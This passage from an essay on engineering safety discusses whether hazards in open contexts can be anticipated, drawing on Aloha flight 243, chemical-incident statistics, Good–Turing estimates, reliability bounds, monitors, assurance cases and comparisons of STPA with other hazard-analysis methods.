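Chu and Ho's argument against the other premise, that machines have a largest model, doesn't depend on that choice. Suppose a grid of cells like the Game of Life is set up to work as a computer. Its supposed largest model records the state of every cell. A second grid has the same cells and the same rule but starts from random states, and almost certainly doesn't work as a computer. The same largest model applies to both grids, so it cannot contain the information that one of them is a computer. Either Rosen's diagram of a computer is not a model of it, or some machines also lack a largest model, in which case lacking one would not distinguish organisms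 from machines. Chu and Ho conclude that Rosen's theorem might be correct but "as it stands now it is unproven".

Even a valid proof that a system has no largest model would not establish the open-world view, which requires a hazard that no model captures. There is no largest whole number, but every whole number is smaller than some other. Similarly, each hazard might have a model that captures it, even if the system has no largest model.

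### Roads and other open contexts

Engineers who have to approve automated vehicles make a more practical case. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues, who work for the car-parts manufacturer Bosch, call a setting such as a public road an open context. They mean that it has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so nobody can list them all. New ones can also appear after the product is on sale.

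A finite statement can cover infinitely many cases, so infinity by itself is no obstacle. For example, the bound of 0.975 on the logistic map holds for every starting value between 0 and 1. Deciding what to include in the description is harder. Poddey and colleagues point out that what needs to be included depends on the design. Metal structures beside the road matter for a car that uses radar, but heat radiation may not matter unless the car has a heat sensor or heat disturbs its other equipment.

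They use the term "deductive gap" for a possible mismatch between a description and what it is meant to represent. As with Ryan's omissions of scope, refining a description will not restore something relevant that was dropped from it. Developers have to return to the stage at which they dropped it.

Testing may not reveal the gap, because engineers tend to leave the same things out of their tests and their models. A car can then pass every test, which seems to confirm a false belief. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence, because people who know they lack evidence can look for it.

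Change over time is the best reason to call the context open. Suppose engineers finished modelling an automated car before rental scooters appeared on the pavements. They could not have tested it with those scooters, but they could still have included a narrow object that leaves the pavement at 7 metres per second, because cyclists already did so. A new object often poses a familiar hazard, and the model then needs only the object's speed and size, not its name. The engineers would have more difficulty if scooter riders behaved in some way that no cyclist or pedestrian did.

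Poddey and colleagues conclude that no complex system in an open context will ever be perfectly valid, meaning entirely free of risk. They therefore aim for a system without unreasonable risk. Like Leveson, they want developers to record their assumptions and monitor them. They add that the monitors should not depend on the same model, because they would then miss the same problems.

Their classification also includes a category for dangerous departures from the model that no monitor covers and that people would discover only through an unacceptable loss. They advise developers to make this category as small as possible, but they do not prove that every product has something in it.

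### Epistemic accidents and Aloha flight 243

Downer argues that some accidents are unforeseeable and unavoidable. He defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technological assumption proves false, even though people had "reasonable and logical reasons to hold that assumption" beforehand. Every test simplifies the world, so engineers have to judge which differences between the laboratory and real use matter. No procedure infallibly separates true beliefs from false ones. Downer infers that engineers will sometimes rely on a well-founded belief that is wrong, and may discover the mistake only when something breaks.

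His main case is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 with 95 people on board had just levelled off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with the front rows of passengers sitting in the open.

Boeing had designed the skin to fail safely, with metal straps dividing it into panels ten inches square. It expected the straps to redirect a growing crack so that a flap of skin would open and release the pressure gradually. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. In one test, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped as intended. In another, they pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design goal, without producing a major crack.

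The weakness was in the long joints where sheets of skin overlapped. On early 737s, glue was supposed to carry the load across the joint, but it often bonded badly. Salt water got in and corroded the metal, and the load passed to the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Downer stresses that the fuselage in the pressure test was new, properly glued and dry, while the Aloha aircraft had spent nineteen years accumulating damage, much of it in warm sea air. It had made 89,680 flights, against a design goal of 75,000. He says engineers widely believed that no such crack could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections.

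### What people knew about the joints

The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident by the American aviation regulator, makes the failure look much less like a surprise:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Airlines report corrosion in the joints, and Boeing advises sealing them. |
| 1972 | Boeing stops making the joints this way and advises airlines to inspect the existing ones for corrosion. |
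| 1974 | Reports begin that the straps are coming unglued. Boeing adds fatigue cracks to the inspections, although nobody has yet seen one in service. |
| 1987 | Airlines have by now found cracks in four joints. Boeing issues an alert that covers all the suspect joints, but the FAA orders inspections of only two. |
| 1988 | A joint that was in Boeing's alert but not in the FAA's order fails on flight 243. |

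The entry for 1974 is especially awkward for Downer because Boeing's engineers suspected the joints would crack before they had seen it happen. They also heard that year that the straps meant to stop a crack were coming loose.

The airline also had its own warnings. The American accident investigators, the NTSB (1989), wrote to its president that Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack in the same joint on another of its 737s. They also examined a joint that Aloha had inspected five months before the accident, and calculated from marks in the metal that five of its cracks were between 0.09 and 0.13 inches long at the time of that inspection. Aloha's equipment could reliably detect cracks longer than 0.08 inches. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded, but she did not tell anyone.

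The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reports that the investigators voted four to one to name Aloha's maintenance as the probable cause. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* also faults the FAA for not ordering inspections of all the joints, and notes that neither Boeing nor the FAA had provided a complete fix for the early bonding problem.

Downer replies that warnings look like warnings only in hindsight, and that maintenance is messier everywhere than people imagine. The FAA partly supports him, saying that the history of the joints was widely known but its implications "were not fully understood". People knew that the joints cracked, but they seem not to have grasped that many small cracks could link up and defeat the straps. The airline could have acted without understanding this, though, because the remedy in Boeing's alert was to inspect the joints.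 Fail-safe designs were also already known to fail, since fatigue cracks from a bad repair had defeated one on a Japan Airlines 747 in 1985. Aloha 243 is therefore a poor example of a hazard that nobody could have anticipated.

Downer expects disagreement about the case and says his thesis would stand without it. He argues that if some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best knowledge is uncertain, then epistemic accidents must exist. He is probably right that they exist as he defines them. But his definition requires only that a false belief was reasonable, and people can anticipate a hazard even when everyone reasonably believes it will not occur. For example, an engineer may have good reason to think the glue will hold and still calculate what happens if it doesn't. If she calculates that the fuselage would tear, she has anticipated the hazard while holding the false belief.

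To show that a hazard was impossible to anticipate, Downer would need a case where dropping the false assumption would not have helped, because nobody knew enough to work out what followed. X-ray burns may be such a case, but his general argument about uncertainty does not show that there are others.

### People and programs that adapt

A design can also make its own model out of date, because people change what they do in response to it. At Boeing and the FAA, confidence in the flapping skin weakened inspections for cracks. The FAA says that in the years before the accident, engineers drew up a programme of extra inspections for older aircraft but left out the thin fuselage skin, because they assumed that any serious damage there would be obvious.

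Aloha also used its aircraft in a way that Boeing had not expected. Its flights between the islands were so short that each aircraft made about three for every hour in the air, twice the rate Boeing had assumed in its maintenance advice. Fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, because the cabin is pressurised once on each. Pilots and mechanics had also come to accept signs of corrosion as normal.

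The remedy for the line of cars, a desired time gap of 2.4 seconds, could provoke a similar response. At 22 m/s it leaves 53 metres between cars instead of 31, and drivers in the next lane may be tempted to move into the space. If a car 5 metres long pulls into the middle, the gaps in front of and behind it are 24 metres each, shorter than the 31 metres that the official wanted to lengthen.

An engineer can include this reaction in her model, as any experienced driver would advise. She may then change the design, and drivers may change their behaviour again, so she needs to find a design and a pattern of behaviour that don't prompt further changes in each other. Programs that learn on the road make this harder because they keep adjusting. A lane-changing program might learn that certain cars always give way, and gradually cut in more closely.

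Prediction also has a logical limit. If the engineer tells a driver that he will brake, he can refuse. No announced prediction of a single action can be right about someone determined to defy it, for much the same reason that Turing's checker fails on a program built to contradict it. But the engineer doesn't need the prediction if the car is safe whether or not the driver brakes, though this may require longer gaps or lower speeds.

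Adaptation is therefore a strong argument against any model that treats behaviour as fixed. It does not show that some reaction escapes every model, since many reactions, such as a driver cutting in, are familiar.

### From an omission to a danger

Every finite model leaves something out, but most omissions are harmless. A model of the line of cars can ignore their colour and what the passengers are listening to. To conclude that no finite model is enough for safety, we need a reason to think that every such model omits something dangerous.

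The number of interactions a model omits does not by itself show that any of them is dangerous. Suppose a model leaves out the interactions in all 9,880 groups of three in a system of forty components, and each is dangerous with the same small probability, independently of the others. At least one is almost certainly dangerous if that probability is one in a thousand, but the chance is only about 1 per cent if it is one in a million. We have to learn the probability from experience with similar systems, and cannot deduce it from the fact that the world is open.

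Experience with airliners counts against the general claim. In later work, Downer himself sets out to explain both why the calculations that predict the reliability of new airframes cannot work in principle and why they work in practice. His *Rational Accidents* likewise treats the safety of civil aviation as something that the limits of tests and models should have made impossible. Airliners fly safely nearly all the time although their designers' models are as finite as anyone else's, so the models behind a mature design must have few dangerous omissions.

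Adaptation is a better reason for worry than the number of omissions, because it means people don't overlook things at random. They stop inspecting the places where they trust the model most, as they did with the fuselage skin, and an error there can do more harm than one in a place they still watch. This makes a dangerous omission more likely than a random sample of harmless details would suggest, though not certain.

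The aviation record may also be a poor guide to newer technology. Downer attributes the safety of airliners largely to conservative design and to decades of lessons from crashes. He therefore expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience. He quotes the head of the FAA, who told Congress in 1980 that learning to understand aircraft takes fifty, sixty or seventy years. The makers of an automated car that receives new software every few months will never have that long to study one design.

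## Protection against hazards nobody has named

The makers of an automated car cannot wait fifty years to find out what their models omit. They may not have to, because some defences work even when nobody knows what causes the danger. A guard rail on a cliff path protects a walker who trips, faints or misreads the map. If engineers can build similar protection into cars and aircraft, a hazard that nobody anticipated need not kill anyone. They would still want to know how much danger remains after they have dealt with every hazard they have listed, and that requires reasoning about what the list omits.

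### Knowing that something is missing

Economists have the same problem with contracts, because people sign them without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because the question has never occurred to him.

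The usual mathematics of knowledge starts from a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the regulations forbid the driveway. Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions on being unaware of an event:

- A person who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she doesn't know.
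- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
- She is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Models of knowledge normally assume as well that people know whatever is true in every state. If we add this assumption to the three conditions, nobody can be unaware of anything. To see why, write $K(E)$ for the states in which the man knows event $E$, $U(E)$ for those in which he is unaware of it, $\neg$ for "all the other states" and $\Omega$ for the full list. Then

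$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing .$$

The first step uses the third condition, and the second step uses the first. By the second condition, he fails to know of his unawareness in every state, so $\neg K(U(E))$ is the whole of $\Omega$. But we assumed that he knows whatever is true in every state, so there is no state in which he is unaware. Assuming instead that people know everything implied by what they know leads to the equally strange result that anyone unaware of one thing knows nothing at all.

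Dekel and colleagues think the problem arises partly because the same states are used for both the analyst's description of the world and the man's own. They suggest giving the man separate, less complete states, in which "the regulations forbid the driveway" is neither true nor false.

The title of their paper is slightly too strong. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what somebody thinks. They construct a standard model with three states in which the conditions hold at the real state and the person is still unaware of something. But they also prove a theorem that needs its conditions to hold only at the real state. If being aware of "p and q" always means being aware of p and of q, and being aware of "not p" means being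 aware of p, then in a standard model a person who is aware of anything is aware of everything. They avoid this conclusion by arguing that some kinds of awareness, such as paying attention, do not meet the theorem's conditions.

These theorems concern unawareness of a particular event. An engineer can't know that she has missed ferries, but she can still suspect that she has missed something, which Dekel and colleagues find quite plausible.

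*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) turns this suspicion into a theory of choice by adding "none of the above" to the list of known outcomes. In its example, a patient chooses between two drugs, each of which can succeed or fail, so there are four states. The extra outcome stands for any unforeseen side effect. Including it gives each drug three possible results and makes nine states, five of which involve something nobody can yet describe. The patient has a degree of belief in those five states and a value for the unknown outcome, which is low if she fears surprises and high if they excite her.

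*Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a similar idea in a simple formula. If $\xi$ is the weight that a person gives to unknown outcomes of an action, $v^*$ the value she puts on them, and $\bar v$ the average value of the outcomes she knows about, the action is worth

$$\xi v^* + (1-\xi)\,\bar v .$$

Suppose the patient values the old drug's known outcomes at 70 on average, the new drug's at 80, and an unknown side effect at −500. If she gives unknown effects a weight of 0.1 per cent for the old drug and 3 per cent for the new one, the old drug is worth 69.4 and the new one 62.6, so she chooses the old drug. She doesn't have to imagine any specific side effect. But if she lowers the weight for the new drug to 0.5 per cent, its worth rises to 77.1 and she switches.

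New discoveries should sometimes lower the weight and sometimes raise it. Karni and Vierø observe that exploration left less of the Earth unknown, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure made biologists realise how much they still had to learn. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to decisions over long periods. A rental company that has just learnt about ferries might reasonably conclude that its list of journeys was poor and expect more surprises than before. The theory allows that response but does not specify what weight the company should use.

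### Estimating the chance of something new

Records of past events can supply a number. Suppose an aviation authority has 400 incident reports and sorts them by kind, and 20 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that the next report will be of a new kind with probability

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{events recorded}}=\frac{20}{400}=5\%.$$

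This works because a report that is the only one of its kind would have surprised someone who had read all the others. That is true of 20 of the 400 reports. If the next report comes from the same source, the chance that it will be of a new kind should be about the same, 20 in 400.

Software testers have adopted the method. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for problems. Even after a long run without a discovery, there may be more to find, but testers can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new.

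A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. The idea comes from betting. A gambler gains 5 per cent of her money after each test without a new kind of failure, and loses 95 per cent after each test with one. If the true chance of a new kind is 5 per cent, the bet is fair, and she has at most one chance in twenty of ever multiplying her money by twenty. If the chance is higher, her prospects are worse. So once her money has grown twentyfold, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance has fallen below 5 per cent. If no new kind of failure appears, this takes 62 tests.

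Early tests usually reveal many new failures, which would ruin a gambler who started betting immediately. Li and colleagues therefore divide the stake among gamblers who start at different times. On real sessions with AI coding agents, their method gave tighter limits than Good–Turing with a simple correction for repeated checking. They also show that no useful limit can be set before testing begins, because the failures might be spread over so many rare kinds that nearly every one is new.

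The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events. If two reports count as the same kind only when every detail matches, all 400 are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. If the only kinds are "equipment" and "people", it is probably zero. Of the definitions that Li and colleagues allow, the most useful for safety is that a failure is new if the existing fixes would not deal with it, though somebody also has to recognise it as a failure.

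Rare kinds cause a subtler problem. Suppose 5,000 kinds of incident each have one chance in 100,000 of being the next to occur. Together they make up 5 per cent, and about twenty of them will appear in 400 reports, nearly all just once, so the Good–Turing estimate is about right. If there is only one such kind, it has a 99.6 per cent chance of being absent from 400 reports, and an absent kind adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate measures how often surprises happen, not how bad they are, so a single rare catastrophe hardly affects it.

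The method also assumes that the events are independent and that their source does not change. If one storm produced fifteen of the twenty unique reports, those fifteen are closer to one surprise than to fifteen. If rental scooters appear on the streets next month, last year's reports are a poor guide to how many new kinds of incident will follow. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the mix of tasks tested and the mix users will bring, but only if the developer knows how the two differ.

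### Three billion hours without a failure

A test that counts failures of every kind doesn't require anyone to name them. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If it has run that long without failing, the 95 per cent upper limit on $\lambda$ is the rate at which such good luck would have had a probability of only 5 per cent:

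$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, engineers need about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years with one machine.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a stricter requirement, typical of flight controls, that the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

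They also examine whether testers can meet the requirement sooner by fixing faults as they find them. In an experiment with one program, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, and the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third.

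Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli reply that nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Programmers may find the same parts of a task difficult and make the same mistakes, so the versions can fail together.

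The bound is more useful for modest targets. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulates 3.65 million hours in a year. If none of them has a certain type of accident, the rate of that accident is probably below about one per million hours, whatever its cause. This again assumes that the hours are independent and that nothing changes. If all the cars drove through the same dry summer, the result is little evidence of how safe they are on ice. Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero, unless the engineers can argue that the old experience still applies. Butler and Finelli add that testing takes even longer if the chance of failure varies during a mission.

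### Margins

Testing can reveal how often unnamed hazards cause harm, but it does not prevent them. A margin can. The distance a car needs to stop from speed $v$ is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 25 m/s, a car needs about 46 metres when the friction is 0.7, as on a good dry road, and about 106 metres when it is 0.3. The second distance is enough whether the friction fell because of rain, wet leaves, spilt diesel or something that no engineer has ever thought of. If the driver can see only 46 metres of clear road, she can get the same protection by slowing down to about 16 m/s.

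This works because all those causes act through one number, the friction. An engineer can put a limit on it without listing what might change it, much as an invariant can cover every path a system might take. But she still has to choose the limit, and a margin designed for a friction of 0.3 is far too short on ice with a friction of 0.1, where the car needs 319 metres. The formula also assumes that the brakes come on at once, and a one-second delay adds 25 metres.

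A margin in one quantity does not help with causes that act through another. If a tree falls across the road 50 metres ahead and the friction is 0.3, the car will hit it however much distance the driver has kept from other cars. People also limit margins because large ones have drawbacks. A road with 319 metres between cars would carry very little traffic.

### Partitions and monitors

Another way to protect a system is to stop one part from harming another. Suppose a single processor runs a car's brake controller and its music player. A fault in the player could overwrite the controller's memory, garble its messages or take up all the processor's time. Rushby recommends strong partitioning, which prevents all of these. The hardware stops the player from writing outside its own memory, and a fixed timetable reserves, say, four of every ten milliseconds for the brakes, whatever the player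 is doing. The engineers therefore do not need a list of the player's faults. Rushby also suggests removing functions that nobody will use, since an off-the-shelf component may do far more than the system requires.

His "crazy idea", as he calls it, is that engineers should build such defences first and then rely on them in their proofs. If a partition keeps any other component from interfering with the brake controller and the wheel sensors, a proof about those two still holds, and the engineers don't have to examine every group of three. They still have to verify the partition, but only once.

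Partitioning a computer's memory and processor time does not prevent hazardous interactions between parts of the physical plant. Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In July 2000 a tyre burst as a Concorde was taking off from Paris, a piece of it struck the wing, and fuel from a ruptured tank caught fire.

The line of cars has a similar route. Kopetz and colleagues use the word "stigmergic" for information that passes through the shared environment, as when one driver changes the traffic and another sees the result. The cars send each other no messages. Each measures the gap ahead by radar, so the swings would grow even if engineers had partitioned every computer perfectly. Kopetz and colleagues advise designers to trace these physical routes as well as the planned messages, and to look for loops.

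Engineers can add a monitor to catch trouble that arrives through a channel the system needs, such as the radar signal. Rushby wants monitors to check components against the requirements of the whole system, and to check whether the assumptions in the components' contracts still hold. Kopetz and colleagues recommend an independent monitor that checks the system's state without checking the process that produced it. In a car, it could compare the gap to the vehicle ahead with the car's stopping distance and brake when the gap gets too short. It would not need a theory of traffic waves, and because it is much simpler than the controller, it is less likely to contain the same errors. Kopetz and colleagues believe that such a monitor could have halted the 2010 stock-market crash without any information about the trading programs.

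Stopping is safe for a market, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Even on the road, a monitor that brakes sharply to protect its own car sends a larger disturbance to the car behind. Engineers need a response that is safe for the whole system, and a monitor that detects deviations early enough to carry it out.

Independence matters here too. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in a thousand. If the monitor's misses are independent of the controller's errors, an error gets through once in 100 million hours. But suppose a tenth of the controller's errors come from a faulty radar that the monitor also uses, so the monitor misses all of those. An error then gets through about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

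### Recording doubts

To help people decide whether these defences are enough, engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for their stricter form of assurance case, Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to record them. The search is meant to counter people's tendency to notice only evidence that supports what they already believe.

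*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the method assesses the support for the argument, the objections to it and the doubts that remain separately, rather than reducing confidence to a single measurement. The aim is a practical form of indefeasible belief, which means roughly that no reasonable further doubt would overturn the conclusion.

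Suppose the case for the line of cars includes the claim that a gap of 106 metres is enough at 25 m/s. "The road may be icy" is a defeater. The developers could answer it by keeping the cars off the road in freezing weather, or leave it as a residual doubt and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "There may be a hazard we have not thought of" is also a defeater, with the same role as Karni and Vierø's "none of the above". No single test can remove it, so the developers can only point to margins, monitors and hours of operation, and explain why the remaining risk is small enough.

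Recent work on Assurance 2.0 pays more attention to the simplifications in models. *Understanding* (2026) borrows the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a statement that is not strictly true but helps people understand something. An example would be the assumption that friction is constant. People using Assurance 2.0 can justify such an assumption with a separate claim about why it does no harm and an assessment of how confident people are in that claim. Defeaters can also keep people from forcing awkward evidence to fit the argument. The paper concedes that the method should represent these falsehoods more explicitly, but a falsehood that nobody has noticed will not be in the assurance case.

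*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems and treats residual risks as a separate problem. According to the paper, the method can help compare one safety case with another, but does not necessarily give an absolute probability that a system is safe. That caution is sensible, because nobody can say much about the probability of a hazard nobody has named. The paper also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so the method is not yet common practice.

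A language model might raise doubts that a tired team would miss, but a longer list of doubts is useful only if somebody can separate the good ones from the rest. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) starts from 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, an adaptive cruise control system and the equipment that protects CERN's particle collider. People had already reviewed the defeaters by hand. The paper reports how far the reviewers agreed and describes an attempt to automate the review.

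### Losses and sensors

None of these defences requires a list of causes, but for each one somebody must first decide what counts as harm. This is why STPA begins with the losses. The rental company's device was a kind of state monitor, and it stopped thieves whatever their method. But nobody had listed stranded customers as a loss, so the device protected against theft and created a new hazard. A manager who counted only thefts would have thought the device a success, even though it left the ferries idle.

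A monitor also needs a sensor that registers the danger early enough. The first people to work with X-rays would have put burnt skin on a list of losses. But they could not feel the rays, and the burns appeared only later, so a monitor triggered by heat or pain would not have raised an alarm in time. The photographic plates Röntgen used for his pictures did register the rays, but nobody yet had a reason to treat a darkened plate as a warning. After people learned that the rays were harmful, radiation workers wore badges of photographic film for that purpose.

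## What accidents and hazard-analysis studies show

X-ray burns are unusual because nobody knew enough beforehand to predict them. In most of the other accidents discussed so far, somebody had already recorded the danger or could have worked it out from known facts. To find out how common each situation is, we can sort interaction hazards into three classes by what people knew before the accident:

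- A hazard was described if somebody had recorded it in enough detail for someone to act.
- It was derivable if nobody had recorded it but it followed from what people knew.
- It needed new knowledge if nobody could have derived it from any model built from what people knew. Such a hazard was impossible to anticipate.

A dated document is enough to show that a hazard had already been described. Showing that it could have been derived requires an actual derivation from facts known beforehand. Nobody can check every possible derivation, so people class a hazard as needing new knowledge when they have found neither a document nor a derivation. A more careful search may change that classification.

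On this scheme, the loss of Mars Polar Lander and the first deadlocks were derivable, and the failure of Aloha 243's joint was largely described. The explosion at Moerdijk looks derivable, because a new test of the changed catalyst would have revealed the danger. But a hazard can be described and still be unanticipated by the people responsible, and this may have happened at Moerdijk. Leveson adds that the change had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion, so somebody in the company had met the hazard. She could not tell whether the people at Moerdijk had heard about it.

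### The 167 chemical incidents

The best attempt to count such cases comes from the chemical industry. In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, reviewed 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. The Board found that over 90 per cent of the 167 incidents involved hazards "documented in publicly available literature accessible to the chemical processing and handling industry".

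Many of these were interaction hazards in the strict sense. The Board attributed 36 per cent of the incidents, or about 60, to incompatible chemicals, meaning substances that react dangerously when mixed. Another 35 per cent were runaway reactions, which produce heat faster than the equipment can remove it. Whether that happens depends on the quantity, temperature and cooling as well as on the chemical.

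American regulators nevertheless used a list of single chemicals. They had taken the most reactive substances on it from a fire-protection standard that rated each chemical's instability from 0 to 4. Like the model of one car behind a steady leader, the ratings were accurate about the part they covered, a chemical by itself or in contact with water, but left out its reactions with other substances. About 60 per cent of the incidents involved chemicals that had no rating or a rating of 0, which meant "no special hazard". Only 10 per cent involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

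The Board concluded that regulators and companies should consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions in each process. The fire-protection standard covered 325 chemicals, which can form 52,650 pairs, more than anyone could be expected to remember. Handbooks and computer programs for identifying dangerous reactions already existed, but the companies the Board surveyed generally did not use them.

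The figure of 90 per cent is an upper limit on the share of incidents whose hazards had been described beforehand. The Board wrote that the hazards "are documented", in the present tense, and some of the entries may date from after the incidents, or even result from them. Anticipating the hazards in the remaining incidents, fewer than 17, did not necessarily require new knowledge either, since a laboratory test of the mixture might have revealed some of those hazards.

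The Board found causes and lessons for only 20 per cent of the incidents, or about 33. Of the incidents with some information about causes, more than 60 per cent involved poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards. OSHA (2004), the American workplace-safety regulator, nonetheless claims on a slide that in over 90 per cent of the incidents "the information necessary to have prevented the incident" was public. The Board had found only that the hazard was in the literature. Preventing an incident may also require knowing that a valve leaks or that two drums carry the wrong labels. Nobody could have checked whether such knowledge was needed in 150 incidents when causes were on record for only about 33.

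The sample also leaves out hazards that companies read about and controlled. Suppose an industry has 1,000 documented hazards and 20 undocumented ones. If companies control 95 per cent of the documented hazards and none of the others, 50 documented and 20 undocumented hazards can still cause accidents. Documented hazards make up 98 per cent of the total but only 71 per cent of those left uncontrolled. Reading the literature may therefore prevent more accidents than a review of accidents would suggest.

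Chemistry is an old science with large handbooks, so the Board's figure is a poor guide to newer technologies. Even for chemicals, the records are thin. In 2002 the Board asked OSHA to start recording reactive incidents in a form that could be used to measure progress. Nineteen years later, the Board closed that recommendation as acceptably answered (*Status Change Summary*, 2021).

### Do better methods find the hazards that matter?

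If most hazards are described or derivable, a good method of analysis ought to find them. Engineers have long used two methods that focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. STPA, a method of looking for unsafe commands, is supposed to find dangerous interactions that FMEA and FTA miss.

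Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The averages were:

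| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of all types found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| FTA | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

The types in the third column include missing inputs, wrong outputs and missing feedback. STPA found the most requirements and the widest range, but it also took the longest. Per minute, its share of the requirements was only about 10 per cent higher than FMEA's.

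Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the share of requirements "recall", which usually means the proportion of all the right answers that someone found. Here the total was whatever the three groups had written, so nobody knew how many important requirements all of them had missed. The three shares add up to 1, which would happen if the researchers combined the lists without removing duplicates, or if no two lists shared an entry. Either way, a group could raise its share by listing more requirements, whether or not they mattered.

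Each method had three group reports, so one energetic group could also have affected the result a good deal. The researchers did not invent STPA, but a member of their research group was developing software to support it. Sulaman and colleagues later applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

A real accident provides a better test because it reveals at least one hazard that mattered. Leveson describes a test of this kind at a fertilizer plant, published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they considered what would happen if a flow, temperature or other quantity departed from its intended value. The team recommended 436 actions but did not identify the need to cut off a supply of seal gas whenever a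 reactor called the methanator shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

A second team then applied STPA to the same system, using only the design information available before the plant opened and without knowing about the fire. They identified the fire's causes and the corrections that would have prevented it. The team was less than half the size of the first and had less than half the time, although its members could ask questions about the system during the analysis. The missing requirement could therefore be derived without knowing the outcome. The 436 actions also show that a long list can omit an important hazard.

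The trial is weaker evidence that STPA is the better method. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead on that point. HAZOP might look better if a fresh HAZOP team analyzed a plant where STPA had missed a hazard. To find out which method misses less, researchers would have to apply both to many plants before anyone knew which would have accidents. Leveson, who invented STPA, points out that many published trials are biased in the other direction because they compare HAZOP experts with people new to STPA.

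### Überlingen

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in the students' exercise, had been involved in a well-known disaster. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

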